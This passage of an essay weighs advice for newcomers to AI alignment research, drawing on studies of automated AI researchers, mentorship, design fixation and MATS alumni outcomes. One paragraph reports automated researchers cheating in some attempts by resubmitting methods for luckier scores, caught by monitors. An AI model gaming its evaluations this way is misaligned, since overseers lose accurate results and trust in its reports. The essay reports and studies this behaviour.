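The improvement on all ten failures carried over to a test the automated researchers had never seen, and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On jailbreaks, for instance, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap. The comparison favors the automated method, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

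In another experiment, closer to trap 6, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers also had a model help align a slightly more capable one, something like what Wentworth's newcomers had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations that test for all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

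These results make "Bad Idea" look too harsh, at least for failures that somebody can measure. A critic can reply that Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they are measurable, which is the streetlight effect again. They say the results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitors caught those attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that these models weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating.

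Soares could go further and say that he never expected trouble at this stage. He complained in 2022 that people planned to wait for evidence from current models, when his view did not predict they would get much more. So the study hardly counts against him, but few experiments on present systems could, so his view is hard to test. Hubinger's description fits the evidence best. Using AI to align AI is a large research topic in which some parts now work well, and the part Soares cares about most is still open.

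Chen and colleagues also suggest that people choose or build the tests, automated researchers find promising methods, and people then refine them. If finding methods takes little effort, choosing the problem becomes a larger part of a newcomer's job.

### Ideas that people reject too early

The game tree and builder/breaker both train people to find faults, and some readers of Wentworth's essay thought the field already did that too readily. A user called moridinamael worried that people drop ideas that aren't guaranteed to work, when they should drop only ideas that are guaranteed to fail. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, in which case the field will have abandoned all of them half-developed.

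Wentworth answered that surprises are certain in a new domain, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail. He thought newcomers often object that a particular failure is unlikely, without seeing that it is one example of a whole class of failures. Pope had complained that the field dismisses ideas too quickly, and Wentworth replied that it is useful to dismiss whatever looks unlikely and move on. One or two people might still pursue such an idea, so that the field's choices don't all depend on the same judgement.

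How well this rule works depends on how easy it is to test an idea. An automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour to run and needs half an hour of training time per method, so trying a doubtful cure for sycophancy is easier than arguing about it, and Pope's complaint is strong. Researchers can't yet run tests for failures that appear only in systems more capable than people, so they have to rely on Wentworth's kind of judgement.

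Guy Raveh objected to the advice about final goals on the EA Forum. He thought that useful innovations, especially in new fields, had come from fragmented research in which nobody was necessarily thinking about a very high-level goal. He also asked how Wasil and Larsen knew that their advice would create a productive field rather than just more people like its current researchers. He gave no examples, but the history of science has plenty. However, his point is about fields, while trap 2 is about individuals. A field can benefit from scattered work even if most of the people doing it get nowhere, and a newcomer with one year of funding may not want to be one of them. Demski allows for both approaches. He thinks it is fine to study a concept simply because it seems important, and recommends builder/breaker to people who want explicit reasons for their choice.

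### Learning judgement from a mentor

Nanda argued in 2025 that beginners should expect to rely on mentors or established research directions when they choose projects. He uses "research taste" to cover every open-ended decision in a project, including which questions to ask and which odd results to pursue. He compares acquiring it to training a neural network, which needs a lot of data. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to learn whether the project was a good idea, so judgement about projects develops slowest. A mentor can supply some of the data by saying which ideas look good and why.

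Nanda also describes how to avoid both harms of trap 6, which this advice might seem to invite. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the student should predict the answer and the reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, they should find out what the mentor knew that they didn't, and repeat the argument back in their own words until the mentor agrees with the summary. This is much the same exercise as "train a shoulder John", spread over a whole project. Wasil and Larsen still disagree with Nanda about order. They want newcomers to attempt the whole problem first so that they understand an agenda, while he thinks newcomers can start on an agenda and learn the reasons for it as they go. His approach seems safer for someone with an attentive mentor, and theirs for someone whose mentor has little time.

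### What the authors chose

Less than six weeks after the seven traps post, Wasil and Larsen argued with Olivia Jimenez in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) that about half of alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI, up from perhaps a fifth. A few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to try to solve the core of the problem. They now thought that only a few people could make major conceptual progress, but that many could write papers showing AI companies why alignment is difficult. They cited the goal misgeneralisation study by Langosco and colleagues as one example of such a paper. They still wanted people with promising ideas about the core of the problem to keep working on it.

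The main argument for buying time was that delaying advanced AI by a year gives every alignment researcher an extra year. It came with a rough estimate that an hour spent buying time would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research. Linch, a commenter, agreed intuitively but made a calculation that pointed the other way. If there are 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people making AI more capable, one more alignment researcher adds 1/300 to the first group's effort, while someone who cancels out one member of the second group removes only 1/30,000 of theirs. On those numbers, buying time is 100 times less efficient. However, the calculation assumes that each person buying time cancels out only one other person, and a safety test that several companies adopt could slow thousands. Other readers feared that inexperienced people would do real damage by trying to influence AI companies.

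The change of mind fits trap 2 better than trap 6. If the real goal is survival, then solving alignment is itself a proxy, and a researcher should be willing to leave it for something that looks more useful. After his time at MIRI, Larsen left alignment research and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. MATS now lists him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a co-author of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. It proposes no alignment method, and its theory of change is presumably close to that of the 2022 argument, that people who can picture the danger will act on it sooner.

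## How much to learn first, and when the opposite advice is right

Traps 1 and 7 both involve preparing for too long, by reading the literature in trap 1 and by studying mathematics and computer science in trap 7.

### Having ideas before reading

Wasil and Larsen think the literature is useful, but they advise newcomers to write down their own ideas before reading all of it. They refer to "cached thoughts", a term from a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. People store conclusions much as a computer caches results, to avoid working them out again. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Cached thought*, these stored solutions may interfere with forming new ones. For example, if a newcomer reads twenty papers on lie detectors and then wonders how to stop an AI from lying, she will probably think of a better lie detector, and may never ask whether people could remove the AI's incentive to lie.

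Jansson and Smith found an effect of this kind among engineers in 1991. They asked final-year students and practising mechanical engineers for as many designs as possible for objects such as a bicycle rack and a measuring device for blind cooks. As *Design fixation* describes, one group also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the required format, and the other received no example. The drawing narrowed the ideas of the people who saw it. Later studies have had mixed results, though one that used the same kind of designers and the same drawing as the original found clear fixation.

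A single drawing is a poor stand-in for a literature, which contains many competing solutions and some reasons why they fail. Teaching people about fixation may also partly reduce it. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius gave three of the original problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that first learned about fixation showed fewer signs of it than the control group (p = 0.025). With so few teams, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result is somewhat reassuring for newcomers who have already read a lot.

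There is much more evidence on whether students learn better if they attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between students who tried the problem before the lesson and students who had the lesson first. In Kapur's version of problem-first teaching, "productive failure", teachers choose problems that students will probably fail to solve. A 2021 World Economic Forum article quotes his advice to "first puzzle over a problem" and explore the principles afterwards.

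| Outcome or group | Effect size (positive favours trying the problem first) |
|---|---|
| Understanding concepts and applying them to new problems | 0.36 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51) |
| The same, where teachers followed productive failure closely | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| Carrying out procedures | −0.03 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.15) |
| Children in grades 2 to 5 | −0.09 |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. At 0.36, the average student who tried the problem first would score higher than about 64% of those who had the lesson first. Sinha and Kapur also estimate an effect of 0.87 after adjusting for publication bias, but that bias normally makes effects look too large, so 0.36 seems the safer figure. About half of the comparisons were between whole classes, which may have differed in other ways, such as having different teachers.

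The benefit was larger when the lesson built on the students' own solutions. A newcomer who has tried to solve a problem should therefore read what others have said about that solution. For general skills, such as designing a fair experiment, the benefit became a slight disadvantage. One explanation is that students practising these skills can't easily tell which attempts have failed. Alignment newcomers have the same difficulty, since a wrong proposal doesn't visibly fail. Someone working alone can produce many bad ideas and learn little from them, so newcomers need someone to criticize their ideas as well as time to try a problem before reading about it.

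These students were also working towards something their teachers already knew, so the studies can't show that beginners have original ideas. Wentworth's complaint about the "same few bad ideas" suggests that they often don't. People who have read nothing about alignment still have cached thoughts from machine learning courses and science fiction, and everyone who took the same courses has the same ones. Writing ideas down before reading is still worthwhile because it takes only an afternoon. Most of the ideas will already be in the literature, along with the reasons they are hard, and the newcomer can spend longer on any that aren't there.

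### Six months or five years

Under trap 7, Wasil and Larsen advise newcomers to learn linear algebra, multivariable calculus, probability theory and basic machine learning very well. Newcomers need only differentiation from calculus, because integration rarely comes up. These choices make sense for people who study neural networks. A network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, which is linear algebra, and training adjusts those numbers to reduce the error, which takes differentiation. Newcomers can learn everything else when their work requires it. The post claims that they can get "near the frontier of alignment knowledge" in about six months to a year, whereas degrees and long reading lists normally take several years.

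Alex HT asked how people should do this in the most upvoted comment on Akash's EA Forum crosspost. The closest thing to an answer is Wasil's 2023 reading list, posted as Orpheus16, which refers readers to two courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alignment 201, for the content itself.

A few weeks before the post, Wentworth guessed, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. Both estimates could be right, because a year may be enough to read most of what matters in a young field, while Wentworth's five years also include the time it takes to give up a first idea and probably several later ones. For example, a researcher who needs ten months to see what is wrong with each idea would take five years to get through six of them, but only one year if arguing with friends cut that to two months each.

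Wentworth thought his summer training had saved the median participant about three years. Larsen, one of the participants, says in his MATS testimonial that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone, which would make Larsen's thirteen weeks equal to at least nine months of private study. Both estimates are impressions, from a teacher and a satisfied student, with no comparison group. When someone asked Wentworth what a new research hub should measure, he suggested how often people switch projects or ideas, but warned that the measure would stop working if people aimed for it.

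His own history supports trap 7. He spent about five years on problems close to alignment before turning to alignment itself, and he estimates that this later saved him three or four years. He gained other things from those years, but as preparation they took more time than they saved. He also expected people who had founded and worked at a few startups to progress faster than people who had never left academia.

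### Degrees and later jobs

Raveh objected to the advice about degrees. He argued that useful innovations had come from people with a wide and deep education that takes years to acquire, and that many researchers who have made important contributions to alignment have PhDs. But many early entrants to the field may have come from universities, in which case contributors would often have PhDs whether or not the PhDs helped. His better argument is that nobody seems close to solving alignment, so we don't know how useful it is to be able to follow the existing research. Reaching the research frontier in six months doesn't achieve much if the field is working on the wrong things.

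Plenty of people find work in the field without a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of alumni of the first four MATS programmes. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%, and 78% were doing alignment research in a job, in an internship or independently. However, only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* also mentions three alumni who were working on making AI more capable, two of them at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic.

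Newer figures look similar. *Applying to MATS*, an announcement for the summer 2026 programme, reports a total of over 500 researchers since late 2021. It says about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team in the field. Another MATS announcement gives the same percentages for alumni who finished before 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered another survey, but MATS warns that they were disproportionately engaged and successful.

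MATS also chooses its participants carefully. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, about 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in the summer 2026 programme, or 18 applicants per place. Many of those it accepted would probably have found work in AI safety anyway. Twelve weeks of training can be enough for people like these, but a typical newcomer can't conclude much from their success. Having a job is also weak evidence of doing useful research, since someone can be employed throughout Wentworth's five years.

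Miller complained that many alignment experts seem to assume everyone entering the field is in their early twenties and doesn't know much about anything. He had also pointed out that people who arrive in mid-career tend to make other mistakes, such as overrating their old field. They have already spent the years that the post warns about in trap 7, so they need to work out how to use what they know. A commenter on Wentworth's essay, foodforthought, suggested pairing them with alignment experts. Outsiders lack the experts' false beliefs but also their true ones, which a partner can supply. Organisers could start by giving senior people from other disciplines a few places at small workshops, and at worst they would waste a place for a few days. The commenter admitted to being a fairly senior outsider who wanted such an invitation.

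### When AI can do the engineering

AI agents can now do much of the technical work that people used to spend years learning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they can do, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has shifted from its usual data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

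The agents did essentially all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, though the researchers had to patch one software bug. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and close to the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts for many of the same faults the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing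 direction.

The agents couldn't tell whether an experiment was strong enough to rule out an idea, or when to start again. A beginner who codes well, has read the literature and has sensible first ideas could fail in the same way. Agents can manage without much of this judgement on tasks with a clear score, as the August 2026 Anthropic study showed. For open questions, developing it now seems a better use of a newcomer's time than a third programming course. This counts against working through a long reading list alone, but not against every degree, because several years with a good supervisor is one way to acquire judgement.

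Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew they were grading AI-written work. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures. Judgement may not stay scarce for long, and the team plans to test stronger models.

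### Good advice for the wrong readers

One LessWrong commenter thought traps 1 to 6 made about as much sense when reversed. Some newcomers do make the opposite mistakes. They may propose ideas without checking whether anyone has tried them, or wait for a perfect theory of change and never start. Others decide that whatever they can't follow must be nonsense, reject the standard frames before they understand them, or debate an intuition that they could have tested. Some refuse to help with a mentor's project until they have a plan for the whole of alignment. If some people fall into the original traps and others into the reverse, readers need to know which group they are in.

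Wasil and Larsen anticipated this with their caveat about the "law of equal and opposite advice". Their example of going too far the other way is a researcher who never spends time learning the relevant mathematics. Scott Alexander's *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* explains the problem well, though it doesn't use their phrase. He points out that a lot of advice helps some people while its opposite helps others, and that people prefer advice that praises what they already do. He worries that dreamy, artistic people read books by artists who tell them to follow their dreams, while cautious people read about secure careers in business.

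Advice can therefore be right for most of its readers and still do net harm. Suppose 100 people read trap 1. Sixty of them read too much, and 20% of these heed the advice and gain four months each. The other 40 already read too little, but they like being told that they needn't read more, so 60% of them heed it and lose three months each:

60 × 0.2 × 4 − 40 × 0.6 × 3 = 48 − 72 = −24 months

If 20% of each group had followed the advice, the net gain would have been 24 months. With these numbers, the advice does more harm than good if people who read too little are more than twice as likely to follow it as people who read too much. A caveat that made half of the 24 misled readers reconsider would cut the loss from 72 months to 36, and the advice would then do some good overall. But the post's caveat comes at the very end, and a reader who enjoyed reading trap 1 may see little reason to apply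 it.

Alexander suggests that readers ask whether the advice and its opposite are each right for roughly equal numbers of people, and whether they chose to be in the audience for this advice. If the answer to both is yes, the opposite deserves at least as much thought. This is hard to apply to LessWrong, because people who enjoy long essays may well read too much, but the site also attracts people who like to think for themselves and would welcome a reason to skip the textbook. Alexander makes an exception for feedback aimed at one person, since whoever gives it can see which mistake that person is making.

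L Rudolf L, an alignment researcher who went through MATS, described a similar pair of errors in 2024 after interviewing several researchers, including Nanda and Langosco. The deferential error is to think research skill is so mysterious that acquiring it requires years in an old institution and a degree. The hubristic error is to assume you can already do research because you can think, code and write. L Rudolf L had some sympathy for the hubristic error, because many good programmers taught themselves. But research seems to give worse feedback than programming, so self-taught researchers can stay wrong for longer.

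Judgement matters so much partly because its effects multiply. In L Rudolf L's example of a four-step proof, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step completes the proof in 41% of attempts, compared with 13% for someone who picks it 60% of the time. L Rudolf L got stuck on some mathematics while writing a master's thesis, and made more progress in an hour with a PhD student than in several hours alone. A professor then took fifteen minutes to find something that worked.

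People making the deferential error can usually say what they will study next, but not which question they need it for. They may have finished several courses without writing down an idea that others could criticise. People making the hubristic error have plenty of ideas but can't name anyone who tried them before or explain why those people stopped. They are often still working on the same project as a year ago, and they think every objection to it concerns an unlikely special case.

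Anyone still unsure can write down their best idea one afternoon and look for it in the literature the next day. If they already know most of what they find, they have probably read enough to start. If the first paper they open explains why the idea fails, they should read a few more.
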